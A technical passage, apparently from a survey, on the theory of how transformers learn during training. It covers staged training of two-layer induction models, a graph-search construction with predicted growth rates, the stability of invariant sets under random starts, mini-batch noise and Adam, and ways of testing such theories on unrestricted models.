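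Nichani and colleagues first trained a two-layer model whose layers append their results to the residual stream. Only three blocks of its weights became large. They then fixed the zeros, and set the large output block to the identity. For $S=10$ and $T=20$, this cuts 5,700 weights to 500: a $T\times T$ matrix $A_1$ of first-layer scores between positions and an $S\times S$ matrix $A_2$ of second-layer scores between symbols. Training has two stages:

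1. $A_1$ starts at zero and trains, while $A_2$ stays at $\beta_0I$ for some small $\beta_0$.
2. $A_1$ stays at its new value, while $A_2$ trains.

The gradient in the first stage has a simple meaning. Up to a small error, the downhill direction for the scores of position $i$ is a positive multiple of

$$\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)g_i,$$

where $p$ is the current attention of position $i$ and the entry $g_{ij}$ measures how informative position $j$ is. For the parent, this entry equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how far they are from being independent. A token further back can influence position $i$ only through the parent, so its entry is always smaller.

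For example, suppose a chain has two symbols. In half of the sequences each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. Then $g_{ij}$ is 0.64 for the preceding token, 0 for the token two steps back and 0.41 for the token three steps back. The score of the preceding token grows fastest, and by the end of the stage that token receives at least $1-O(1/T)$ of the attention.

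In the second stage, symmetry between the symbols reduces $A_2$ to one number, which grows to order $\log T$ when each tree in the graph is a single chain. The gap between the final loss and its minimum then shrinks as a power of $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor. The trained model also predicts well on transition tables unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too rare. Later analyses can reuse such a stage. For example, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) trains a different first layer that reaches the same attention pattern, then takes the second-stage theorems from Nichani and colleagues without reproving them.

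#### The feedback that staging removes

The factor $\beta_0$ multiplies the whole first-stage gradient, and it would change during joint training. This matters in the three-number equations, where a growing $\beta$ speeds up the growth of $\alpha$, which in turn speeds up the growth of $\beta$ through the factor $e^\alpha$.

| Training plan, with $\gamma$ already near 1 | Time until the first layer's or the model's attention sharpens |
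|---|---|
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together | About $2.5N^2$ |
| $\alpha$ alone, with $\beta$ frozen at 0.1 | About $20N^2$ |
| $\beta$ alone, with $\alpha$ frozen at 0 | Order $N^3$ |

Staging therefore changes the training time by a large constant or even by a power of $N$, although all the plans can end at the same attention pattern if the other layer is trained afterwards. It also fixes the order in which the layers learn. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer first, whereas in the joint equations $\beta$ starts to grow before $\alpha$. Their theorem is good evidence that the gradient can identify the hidden graph, but it does not show which layer would learn first if both were trained together.

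The three-step proof of Bietti and colleagues works in the opposite direction, from the output matrix down to the first layer. A single step per matrix can be enough because it already points the weights in the right direction. Suppose a model must recover a token $y$ from the sum of its embedding and a random positional vector. After one step of size $\eta$ from zero, the weight matrix is

$$W=\frac{\eta}{V}\sum_{k=1}^V u_k\,(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^\top,$$

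where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $u_k$ the output vector of token $k$, $\mu_k$ the average input for that token and $\bar\mu$ the average over all inputs. Positions contribute equally to $\mu_k$ and $\bar\mu$, so they cancel. The right token gets a score of about $\eta/V$ and every other token a score of order $\eta/V^2$, which makes the most likely prediction correct whatever the step size.

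In the last of the three steps, Bietti and colleagues also replace the second layer's softmax with its linear approximation around uniform attention, $p_t\approx\frac1T(1+u_t-\bar u)$ for scores $u_t$ with average $\bar u$. The analysis stops after that step, so it cannot show an improved first layer strengthening the second layer's gradient. In their experiments, training the two key matrices together seemed to help, and they suggest feedback between the layers as a possible reason. The first layer also learned to find the previous token much faster at early positions than at late ones, a difference that a model with a single number $\alpha$ for all positions cannot represent.

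Staged training is still used. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) trains the first layer of a reduced two-layer model and then the second, citing Bietti and colleagues' observation that layers converge in distinct phases. Their work supports separate phases but counts against this order, because they found the second layer's key matrix easier to learn before the first layer's. In the 2026 analysis, the second layer starts at the identity, so it can already match similar tokens while the first layer trains.

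### Depth-first search, from construction to growth laws

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, take an analysis from hand-built weights to numerical predictions. They also provide Lean proofs of their theorems, so readers mainly need to judge the assumptions. The task is to find a path through a directed graph by depth-first search. The search moves from the current vertex to an unvisited child. If there is none, it backtracks to the vertex from which it first reached the current one. The prompt lists the edges, the target and the starting vertex (the root), and the model writes out the search one vertex at a time.

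#### Two heads for two kinds of move

The first layer copies information from the preceding token into each token. One token for each edge in the prompt then contains both ends of that edge, and each token in the written search contains the current and previous vertices. The second layer has two heads without a softmax.

The forward head adds $c_1$ to the destination of every edge that leaves the current vertex and subtracts $c_1$ from a vertex for each time it has appeared in the search so far. For each arrival at the current vertex, the backtracking head adds $c_2$ to the vertex the search came from, and for each departure, it subtracts $c_2$ from the vertex the search went to. Both heads replace negative totals with zero. The constant $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$.

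Suppose vertex 1 has children 2 and 3, and the search so far is 9, 1, 2, 1.

| Vertex | Forward head | Backtracking head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, an unvisited child | $c_1$ | 0 | $c_1$ |
| 2, a visited child | $c_1-c_1=0$ | $c_2-c_2=0$ | 0 |
| 9, the parent | $-c_1$, set to 0 | $c_2$ | $c_2$ |

The model moves to vertex 3. After it returns, the score of 3 also drops to zero, and the parent has the highest score. Small errors in the first layer's copies change these scores slightly but not their order. With $N$ vertices, this construction needs a representation size (heads × width × precision) of order $N\log N$. By a communication argument like that of Sanford and colleagues for the induction task, one layer would need a size of order $N^2$ on dense graphs.

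#### From 1,024 weights to eight numbers

Ma and Sojoudi keep the first layer and the second layer's value and output matrices at their constructed values, and train four $N\times N$ blocks of the second layer's merged key-query matrices, two per head. For $N=16$, these blocks contain 1,024 weights.

All training examples come from one small graph, in which a short chain leads to a hub with $K$ children. The model trains on the $2K+2$ moves that enter the hub, visit each child and return, and then leave the hub. The loss averages over every relabelling of the vertices. A symmetry argument like the one used for the induction head shows that blocks that start with one value on the diagonal and another off it keep that form during training, so eight numbers describe the four blocks.

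If all eight numbers start equal, the model starts exactly at the kink in the function that removes negative totals, and what happens next depends on the derivative assigned there. If that derivative is set to zero, as is common, the backtracking head never becomes active. The theorem therefore assumes that two of the off-diagonal values start slightly below the diagonal ones. The starting values must be small, of order $1/N^2$ or less, but they already favour the right matches.

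#### Why one score grows twice as fast

Four combinations of the eight numbers determine the behaviour. In the forward head, $x_1$ is the weight of edges that leave the current vertex, and $x_2$ is the weight with which visited vertices are cancelled. In the backtracking head, $y_1$ is the weight of arrivals at the current vertex relative to arrivals elsewhere, and $y_2$ is the same for departures. The gaps $x_1-x_2$ and $y_1-y_2$ stay bounded, so two equations capture the long-run growth. With $X=x_1$ and $Y=y_1$, their main terms are

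$$\dot X=a\,e^{Y-X},\qquad \dot Y=b\,e^{-Y}-\tilde a\,e^{Y-X},$$

where $a$, $\tilde a$ and $b$ vary but stay between positive constants.

Each exponential is roughly the probability of a mistake. An unvisited child has score $X$ and the parent has score $Y$, so the model wrongly backtracks with probability about $e^{Y-X}$. When it should backtrack, irrelevant vertices have scores near zero, and it picks one of them with probability about $e^{-Y}$. Cross-entropy training corrects each mistake at a rate proportional to its probability, so both probabilities shrink like $1/t$. Up to bounded terms, and with the learning rate set to one, the second probability gives $Y=\log t$ and the first gives $X=Y+\log t=2\log t$.

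Ma and Sojoudi checked these laws with $N=16$ and $K=8$ by fitting each quantity against $\log t$.

| Quantity | Predicted slope | Eight-number equations | Full-matrix runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, edges out of the current vertex | 2 | 1.99 | 1.966 |
| $x_2$, cancelling visited vertices | 2 | 2.00 | 1.996 |
| $y_1$, arrivals | 1 | 1.00 | 0.990 |
| $y_2$, departures | 1 | 1.00 | 0.990 |

Solving the eight-number equations numerically up to $t=10^9$ gives the closest agreement with the asymptotic formulas, with values of 1.99, 2.00, 1.00 and 1.00. This confirms that the formulas describe those equations, but it could not have revealed an error in the reduction to eight numbers. The full-matrix runs test that reduction, using ten million steps of gradient descent with 128 random relabellings per step to reach $t=5\times10^5$.

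"Full-matrix" refers only to the four trained blocks. The embeddings, the entire first layer, the second layer's value and output matrices, the readout and the remaining blocks of the key-query matrices stayed fixed. The runs show that 1,024 weights behave like eight numbers when the rest of the algorithm is already in place. They do not show that a model can learn both operations, copying the preceding token and searching, at the same time. Ma and Sojoudi name the fixed first layer as a limitation.

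Within those limits, the test was demanding because random batches lack the exact symmetry of the full average. Early in training, the two backtracking blocks reached a relative distance of up to 0.9 from the eight-number form. By the end, the distance was below 0.001, and the effective numbers agreed with the reduced equations to within 0.03. With batches of at least 8,192 relabellings, the distance never exceeded 0.03.

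#### Predictions for new graphs

The theorem also covers graphs that were not used in training. For most moves the loss falls like $1/t$, but for a return to the root, which never occurs in the training moves, it falls like $t^{-(N-1)/N}$. The difference comes from a small weight on departures from other vertices, which drifts towards $-\frac1N\log t$. Its effect cancels for every parent except the root, because the search has arrived at each of them at some point. The search starts at the root, so the effect does not cancel there, and the root's score grows more slowly than that of other parents.

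Ma and Sojoudi tested the eight-number solution on 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-vertex graphs, some with cycles. The loss fell with exponents of −1.000 for forward moves, −1.000 for returns to other parents and −0.9375 (exactly $-15/16$) for returns to the root.

The slower exponent hardly matters in practice. The largest losses came from vertices with both an unvisited child and an edge back to their parent. At these vertices, the parent receives a score of $y_1$ from the backtracking head and an extra $x_1-x_2\approx5$ from the forward head. The model chose correctly in these states only from $t\approx20{,}000$, compared with $t\approx40$ for all others. Their loss falls like $1/t$ but is about $e^5\approx150$ times larger than it would be without the extra score. If the other constants are similar, returns to the root will have the largest loss only from around $t=10^{35}$.

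## Starting outside the restricted form: random initialisation, finite batches and Adam

The proofs that training stays inside a restricted set assume that it starts there. A random start has probability zero of lying in a lower-dimensional subspace, so for ordinary training it matters what happens to weights that start nearby. A loss with two weights shows how misleading the restricted analysis can be:

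$$L(a,b)=\frac{(a+b-2)^2}{4}+\frac{\left((a-b)^2-4\right)^2}{32}.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the loss unchanged, so gradient descent that starts with $a=b$ keeps $a=b$. On this line the loss is $(a-1)^2+\tfrac12$, and training ends at $a=b=1$ with loss $\tfrac12$. Setting $a=2$ and $b=0$ gives a loss of zero, but a theorist who tied the two weights would conclude that the model cannot get below $\tfrac12$.

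Let $s=a+b$ and $d=a-b$. The first term of the loss pushes $a$ and $b$ equally and so has no effect on $d$. Gradient flow gives

$$\dot s=2-s,\qquad \dot d=d\left(1-\frac{d^2}{4}\right),\qquad d(t)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+(4/d_0^2-1)\,e^{-2t}}}\quad\text{for } d_0>0.$$

| Initial $a-b$ | Time until the gap between $a$ and $b$ is 1 | Final $(a,b)$ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | (1, 1) | ½ |
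| 0.1 | 2.4 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 0.001 | 7.1 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 14.0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| −0.001 | 7.1 | (0, 2) | 0 |

Starting ten times closer to the line only delays the departure by $\ln 10\approx2.3$.

### When an invariant set attracts

The equation for $d$ has a general counterpart. Let $S$ be an invariant subspace and let $x$ be the part of the weights orthogonal to it. The gradient has no orthogonal part on $S$, so close to $S$

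$$\dot x\approx-H\,x,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss in the directions orthogonal to $S$. If all eigenvalues of $H$ stay above some positive number along the path, small departures shrink and the set attracts nearby runs. This property is called transverse stability. A negative eigenvalue makes departures grow. In the example $H=-1$, so $d$ at first grows like $e^t$. Because $H$ depends on the position within $S$, a set can repel training early on and attract it later.

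The reduced equations contain no information about $H$. If the $-4$ in the example is changed to $+4$, the loss on the line is still $(a-1)^2+\tfrac12$, and the restricted model trains exactly as before. But now $\dot d=-d(1+d^2/4)$, so training converges to the line from every starting point, and $\tfrac12$ is the lowest possible loss. To tell these cases apart, a theorist has to differentiate the full loss in directions that the restriction removes, or perturb the weights and check whether their absolute distance from the set shrinks. For the 28-dimensional set of Musat and colleagues, the evidence for attraction is only observational.

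### How far two nearby runs can separate

A general bound needs only a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose that the gradients at any two points differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the points, and let $r(t)$ be the distance between two gradient-flow runs. Then $\dot r\le Kr$, and Grönwall's inequality gives

$$r(t)\le r(0)\,e^{Kt}.$$

If one of the runs also follows a gradient with an error of at most $\delta$, the bound increases by $\frac{\delta}{K}(e^{Kt}-1)$. This covers the case where the restriction discards a small part of the gradient.

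Positive curvature brings gradient-flow runs closer together, so $K$ in the first bound can be replaced by $\mu$, the strongest negative curvature in the region between the runs. In the example, $K=2$ and $\mu=1$. For $d_0=0.001$ at $t=7$, the first bound on the gap is about 1,200, the sharper bound is about 1.10, and the true gap is 0.96. Even the sharper bound is too large to rule out that the full run is already far from the restricted one.

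Long plateaus make the general bound useless. In the three-number equations of Muşat and colleagues, the loss for 16 item-label pairs drops at about $t=640$. Even with $K=0.05$, the bound would let an initial difference grow by then by a factor of $e^{32}$, or about $8\times10^{13}$. If a saddle causes the plateau, a smaller initialisation does not help, because a start at distance $\varepsilon$ from a saddle with growth rate $\mu$ takes a time of about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\mu$ to escape, and $\varepsilon e^{\mu t}$ reaches 1 at that time.

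Theorists have stronger results near the saddle. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between the true path and its linear approximation by $C\varepsilon^2e^{2\mu t}$. When the displacement has grown to 0.1, the error is at most $0.01\,C$. The linear equations therefore describe most of the plateau. They also predict the line along which training leaves the saddle, provided that one direction is the most unstable and the start has some component along it.

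The sign of that component determines which side of the saddle training moves towards. Starting from $d_0=0.001$ leads to $(2,0)$, and starting from $d_0=-0.001$ leads to $(0,2)$. These solutions are 2,000 times as far apart as the starting points. Both have zero loss here, but a saddle can also separate solutions of different quality.

### Small random starts

Muşat and colleagues start all weights at zero and defend this as a reasonable approximation to a small random start. In the two-weight example, the approximation is good until about time $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and wrong afterwards. A zero-start theorem can therefore describe early training from a small random start without attraction, but a claim about where training ends also requires attraction.

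In some models, training that starts at zero stays there. One example is a diagonal linear network, which replaces each weight of a linear model with a product of scalars, making zero a saddle point. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) instead studies the limit of ever smaller nonzero starts. Earlier work had proved that two-layer networks of this kind move from saddle to saddle until they reach the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The 2026 paper extends the analysis of these jumps between saddles to deeper networks.

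#### An attention model that leaves its invariant set

Chen, Lin and colleagues follow a one-layer softmax transformer from a random start of size $\varepsilon$. It has trainable embeddings, separate key and query matrices and an output matrix, but no value matrix. The data come from a Markov chain with one frequent token and several equally rare ones. Training goes through four stages:

1. The embedding and output matrices grow and become nearly rank one, while the attention weights stay at size $\varepsilon$, as in the analysis of Chen and Luo.
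2. The model approaches a second saddle, where it predicts only the overall token frequencies. The attention weights grow exponentially there, and attention concentrates on the frequent token.
3. All the matrices are now close to a rank-one set that gradient flow preserves. Within this set the embeddings of the frequent and rare tokens move apart, which weakens the attention to the frequent token.
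4. The embeddings grow in a new direction, outside the rank-one set, and the model begins to distinguish the rare tokens from one another.

The last stage depends on an asymmetry in the data. If the rare tokens are equally frequent, the rank-one set contains a critical point at which the linearised equations do not push the weights out of the set. Chen and colleagues then take three tokens and make one of the two rare ones more frequent by $\delta$ and the other less frequent by $\delta$. Under a mild further condition, departures from the set grow at a rate of order $\delta$, while any growth inside it has a rate of at most order $\delta^2$. An analysis of perfectly symmetric data, for which invariance is easiest to prove, would therefore miss the mechanism by which the model learns more.

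Simulations with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01 went through all four stages, and the cycle then repeated for the next most frequent token. On the WikiText and TinyStories datasets, the same simplified model also focused on frequent tokens and later moved away from them. Chen and colleagues prove theorems about behaviour near the critical points and rely on experiments for the transitions between them.

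#### Random starts in high dimensions

A random start can also lie almost exactly in an invariant set. The regression model in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* has an invariant set on which three overlaps between vectors are zero. Two random unit vectors in $D$ dimensions have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt D$, or 0.01 at $D=10{,}000$. As $D\to\infty$, the three overlaps vanish and the random start belongs to the set. At finite $D$, whether the set remains a good description of training depends on its transverse stability and on how long training lasts.

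Low-dimensional training paths are weaker evidence of confinement than they may seem. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) trained attention-only models to add marked numbers in a sequence. The training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small batch, and was repeated with 20 random seeds. Three or four principal components captured 90% of the variance in each weight matrix's path, although each matrix has 16,384 entries. But about six components are enough to capture 90% of the variance in a random walk in a very high-dimensional space. The directions also changed from seed to seed, so the runs did not approach one fixed subspace of the kind that the confinement theorems describe. When MLPs were added, the paths no longer clearly collapsed to a few dimensions.

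### Finite batches

Symmetries of the architecture, such as the exchange of two heads, hold for every batch, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the linear invariant sets arising from these symmetries are also invariant under SGD. Symmetries of the data, by contrast, hold only on average. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's symbol-detection proof, for instance, the irrelevant symbols receive the same attention in expectation but not in each string.

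A batch therefore pushes the weights slightly out of a set that depends on data symmetry. Let this push have standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction, and let $\eta$ be the step size. If the set attracts with curvature $h$, the weights settle at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{\eta/(2h)}$ from it when steps are small. If departures from the set instead grow at rate $\mu$, a run that starts exactly in the set soon behaves as if it had started about $\sigma\sqrt{\eta/(2\mu)}$ away. For $\sigma=0.1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\mu=1$, that distance is about 0.007. With this noise in $d$, the two-weight model would leave the line at around $t=5$, even from an exactly symmetric start.

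#### Noise that pulls weights in

Batch noise has a different effect when it vanishes on the set, as it does for identical heads. Suppose each step multiplies a small difference by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the mean difference grows. But two steps, one with each factor, multiply the difference by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so the difference shrinks in a typical run.

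*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) uses this effect to explain how SGD can be drawn to invariant sets that repel gradient flow. In one dimension, the continuous-time version is $dx=\mu x\,dt+\zeta x\,dB$, where $B$ is Brownian motion and $\zeta$ is the noise strength. Then $\log|x|$ drifts at the rate $\mu-\zeta^2/2$, so the invariant set $x=0$ attracts if $\mu<\zeta^2/2$. Noise of this kind with $\zeta^2>2$ would keep the two-weight model at loss ½. Since $\zeta^2$ is proportional to the step size, smaller steps weaken the effect, as do larger batches.

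The one-dimensional condition does not carry over to many directions. If equally strong, independent noise acts in $k$ orthogonal directions, the drift becomes $\mu+(k-2)\zeta^2/2$, so noise pushes outwards when $k$ exceeds 2. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that noise alone can trap training only if there are few such directions. Otherwise, trapping requires weight decay or an inward gradient. Two heads of size 64 in a model of width 768 differ in 196,608 weights. Noise could still merge them if it acted mainly along a few directions, but a theorist would have to show this for the model in question.

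Noise also affects the balance between separately trained matrices. In the scalar model $w=uv$, a step with gradient $g$ multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$. Full-batch training stops reducing the imbalance once $g$ reaches zero, but mini-batch gradients keep fluctuating and so continue to reduce it. With $\eta=0.01$ and $g$ of typical size 1, the imbalance falls by a factor of $e$ about every 10,000 steps. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves for a broad class of symmetries that SGD approaches a balance point that does not depend on where it starts, whereas the end point of gradient descent depends strongly on the starting point. In the scalar model, noise therefore makes the balanced equation for merged weights more accurate late in a long run.

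### Finite steps

A linear invariant set stays invariant for any step size $\eta$, but its stability can change. Gradient descent multiplies a small departure from the set by $1-\eta h$ at each step, so the departure shrinks only if $0<h<2/\eta$. With $h=50$ and $\eta=0.05$, the factor is −1.5. Each step then moves the weights to the other side of the set and 1.5 times as far from it, although gradient flow would bring them back towards it.

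Step-size limits derived in the restricted model can also be too high for the full model. Along the line $a=b$ the curvature is 1, and gradient descent converges for any $\eta$ below 2. At the better solution $(2,0)$ the curvature across the line is 2, so gradient descent on the full model can converge there only if $\eta<1$. Small steps change the escape very little compared with gradient flow. At $\eta=0.1$, the plateau lasts about 5% longer.

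### Adam

Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v_i$ of its square. After a correction for their zero start, it updates every weight separately:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+c},$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant. On the first step the fraction is practically the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a noticeable gradient moves by $\eta$.

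Adam applies the same rule to every weight, and reversing a gradient's sign reverses the update. It therefore commutes with any change that reorders weights or flips their signs, but not with rotations in general. For example, the gradient $(1,0)$ gives a first step of length $\eta$, but the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees gives a step of length $1.41\,\eta$.

#### Which invariant sets survive

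A symmetry proof carries over to Adam if it uses only reorderings and sign flips of the weights. Such proofs cover the line $a=b$ and identical heads. Adam generally does not preserve a line such as $b=2a$, even if gradient descent does, because a gradient proportional to $(1,2)$ gives a first step with equal components.

The 19-number theorem of Muşat and colleagues still holds with Adam if Adam uses the population gradient, because the flips and swaps in its proof only rearrange the entries of each weight matrix and change their signs. One can also check this directly, since when a block of the gradient is a multiple of the identity, Adam changes all the diagonal entries of the corresponding weight block by the same amount and leaves the off-diagonal entries at zero.

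The 28-number theorem of Musat and colleagues does not carry over in general, because its positional part relies on rotations of sinusoids. The matrix for looking one step back rotates the positional components of frequency $\omega$ by an angle $\omega$. For every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, Adam's first step turns such a gradient into a multiple of a 45-degree rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega&-\sin\omega\\\sin\omega&\cos\omega\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

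With blocks of two tokens, no combination of the two allowed positional matrices gives this result at more than one such frequency. The token part would remain intact if each token had its own coordinate, but not for orthonormal embeddings in general.

Finite batches cause a further problem. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, so a weight whose average gradient is zero but whose batch gradients fluctuate performs a random walk of about $\eta\sqrt T$ in $T$ steps. This distance doesn't depend on the strength of the noise, as long as the noise is well above $c$. For $\eta=0.001$ and $T=10{,}000$, it is 0.1, compared with 10 for a weight whose gradient always has the same sign. Larger batches would keep SGD closer to the restricted set, but they barely reduce the random walk under Adam.

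#### Separate keys and queries under Adam

Rotating the key and query matrices of a head together leaves all attention scores unchanged. The rotated and original heads also keep the same key-query matrix throughout training under gradient descent, but not under Adam. For example, suppose a weight is the dot product of two vectors and training increases it. The weight starts at 0.01 whether both vectors are $(0.1,\,0)$ or both are $(0.0707,\,0.0707)$, but after one Adam step with $\eta=0.01$ it is 0.0121 in the first case and 0.0130 in the second.

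No equation for the product alone can reproduce both runs, so the corrected equation for merged weights, which is exact for gradient flow from a balanced start, has no counterpart for Adam. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, makes a related point about the balance that equation relies on. Gradients never point in directions that change the keys and queries but not the scores, but more elaborate optimisers can move in those directions, as small experiments confirmed.

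In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested the effect on a two-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started with the same function, but one had rotated keys and queries. Both saw the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh added a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$ to an unrotated copy. Scalar-Adam, a variant that divides all gradients by the same number, commutes with rotations.

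| Optimiser | Rotated pairs during training | Effective rank of the change in the key-query matrix |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | As close as the control | 12.3 |
| Scalar-Adam | As close as the control | 14.2 |
| Adam | Apart from the first step | 17.1 |

With Adam, the first step separated the outputs of the rotated pairs by four orders of magnitude more than those of the control. By the end, the key-query matrices differed by 56%. The last column is relevant to results such as that of Sheen and colleagues, who prove that gradient flow on separate keys and queries favours low rank. Adam weakens such a preference, partly because it breaks the symmetry. On a separate task, recovering a rank-three matrix from incomplete measurements, Singh attributes about 30% of Adam's disadvantage relative to scalar-Adam to the broken symmetry and the rest to the unequal step sizes.

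Reducing Adam's step size does not make it follow gradient flow. In Singh's matrix-completion experiments on hyperspectral images, scalar-Adam approached the gradient-descent solution as the step size shrank, but Adam's distance from that solution levelled off at 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes. Singh also proves that dividing the whole gradient by one positive number, which may vary over time, changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path. In the small-step limit, results about paths and end points can therefore carry over to methods like scalar-Adam, but results about training times cannot.

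#### Plateaus and the order of learning

Even when Adam preserves an invariant set, it can change the order of events inside it. In the discussion of merging, the two factored weights had targets 1 and 0.25, and here all factors start at 0.01. Sign descent, which is Adam without the running averages, increases every factor at the same constant speed.

| Time to reach half of the target | Target 1 | Target 0.25 |
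|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 4.6 | 15.6 |
| Sign descent | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The plateaus disappear and the order of learning reverses. Adam's averages would change these times but not the cause, which is that a weight with a small gradient can now be learned without that gradient growing first. Predictions about plateau lengths and the order of learning therefore need a separate analysis for Adam, even when the symmetry proof carries over.

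Even an optimiser that respects rotations may not learn in the same order as gradient descent. Muon, which gives all singular directions of a matrix update the same size, passes Singh's symmetry test. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies an idealised Muon on the linear-attention regression task in which gradient flow learns one head at a time. Singh cites this work as showing that Muon can lose the tendency to learn simple structure first. The theorem on attention assumes that the starting weights align with the eigenvectors of the data, so it does not cover general random initialisation.

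Experiments on language models confirm that the choice of coordinates affects Adam's performance at larger scales. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports the same for a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters.

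Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, changed the architecture instead, adding random, untrained biases to the queries and values of 124-million-parameter models. These biases remove the rotational symmetry inside each head. The change narrowed and sometimes closed the gap between simple optimisers and adaptive ones such as AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The symmetry that theorists use to simplify attention therefore affects how well different optimisers train it.

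## Testing the conclusions on models trained without the restriction

When theorists cannot prove that a result holds under random initialisation, finite batches and Adam, they can still test it by training models without the restriction. Agreement with the individual entries of a weight matrix is stronger evidence for a theory than agreement with a loss curve that falls in steps, because many theories predict such a curve and few predict the entries.

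### Four kinds of test

| Test | How failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lift one restriction at a time | The predicted behaviour changes or disappears | Effects that appear only when two restrictions go together |
| Compare rates and orderings | A slope, a dependence on size or an order of events is wrong | Other mechanisms with the same rate or order |
| Project trained weights onto the restricted form | Much of the weight lies outside it, or the model depends on the part outside | How training got there, and how fast |
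| Retrain on natural data | The behaviour does not appear | Whether the proposed mechanism causes it |

Lifting restrictions one at a time shows which assumption a result depends on. For example, *To Use or not to Use Muon* predicts that an idealised Muon learns all the heads of a linear-attention model at the same time. The proof uses a reparameterisation, but the heads still learned together in an experiment without it. Lifting restrictions one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several are lifted together. Suppose a restriction fixes the last row of both the key and the query matrix at zero. Freeing one row changes no attention score, because the two rows affect the scores only through their product, which stays zero. Freeing both and starting them at small random values can give the head a new direction in which to compare tokens.

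Two models can reach the same final loss by different routes, as models with merged and separate weights can, so comparing how fast their losses fall is a more demanding test than comparing final losses. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) first derives learning curves for linear attention reduced to a single matrix, then derives a new equation for separately trained key, query and value matrices. The simulated curves closely match the new power law. The test still keeps two vectors fixed and starts the other weights small and balanced. Similar exponents are also hard to tell apart. The fitted slopes of −1 and −15/16 in the graph-search analysis imply losses whose ratio changes by only 15% for each tenfold increase in training time.

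For the projection test, let $c$ be the cosine similarity between a trained matrix and the predicted one, both flattened into vectors. The share of the trained matrix's squared norm that lies outside the direction of the prediction is $1-c^2$. A cosine of 0.9 leaves 19% outside, and a cosine of 0.7 leaves 51%. Images of trained matrices, such as those that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used to choose which blocks to fix, do not give this number. A small remainder can still matter, so the experimenter should also delete it and measure the loss. Constrained training deletes the remainder after every step, which also tests whether it affects the path of training.

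Shen and colleagues object that models trained only on regression prompts may work differently from language models. Using natural data answers this objection, but it usually means changing the architecture, the optimiser and the task together. It is then hard to tell why a prediction failed, and another theory may explain a successful prediction equally well.

### Rank growth in ordinary transformers

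Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, prove that a restricted transformer learns in stages. Their model can have many layers and heads and keeps the softmax, but all key, query, value and output matrices are diagonal, and only these matrices train. The network depends on them only through products $u_iv_i$, where $u$ holds the key and value entries and $v$ the query and output entries. Each product trains like the factored weight $w=uv$ in the discussion of merging, so $u_i$ and $v_i$ grow exponentially while $g_i$, the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the product, is roughly constant. Starting at size $\alpha$, they take about $\ln(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$ to reach order one. The pair with the largest $|g_i|$ reaches this size first, while the others are still tiny. The loss then drops quickly, the weights settle near a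 new stationary point, and the $g_i$ take new values.

If two pairs have $|g|=1$ and $|g|=0.5$, and $\alpha=0.0001$, the first pair becomes active at $t=9.2$, when the second has grown to 0.01. If learning the first pair lowers the second pair's $|g|$ to 0.25, the second needs another 18.4 units of time, and the loss stays on a plateau until $t=27.6$. Each stage adds at most one to the rank of a single key-query or output-value matrix in the whole network. The first stage must involve an output-value matrix, because attention receives no training signal until then.

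The theorem assumes that only one pair becomes active at a time and that each stationary point is a strict minimum over the weights already active. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these conditions on a single diagonal head by perturbing its weights during training. The stages were visible at $\alpha=0.01$ and became sharper as $\alpha$ fell to $10^{-32}$. The theorem excludes losses such as cross-entropy, under which the weights may grow indefinitely.

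Boix-Adserà and colleagues lifted all these restrictions together in their tests on ordinary models. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on WikiText-103, training all layers with full matrices, Adam and cross-entropy. Ordinary random matrices already have high rank, so they measured the stable rank of the change in the key-query and output-value products since the start of training. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so directions with small singular values add little to it. For example, singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give $11/9\approx1.2$.

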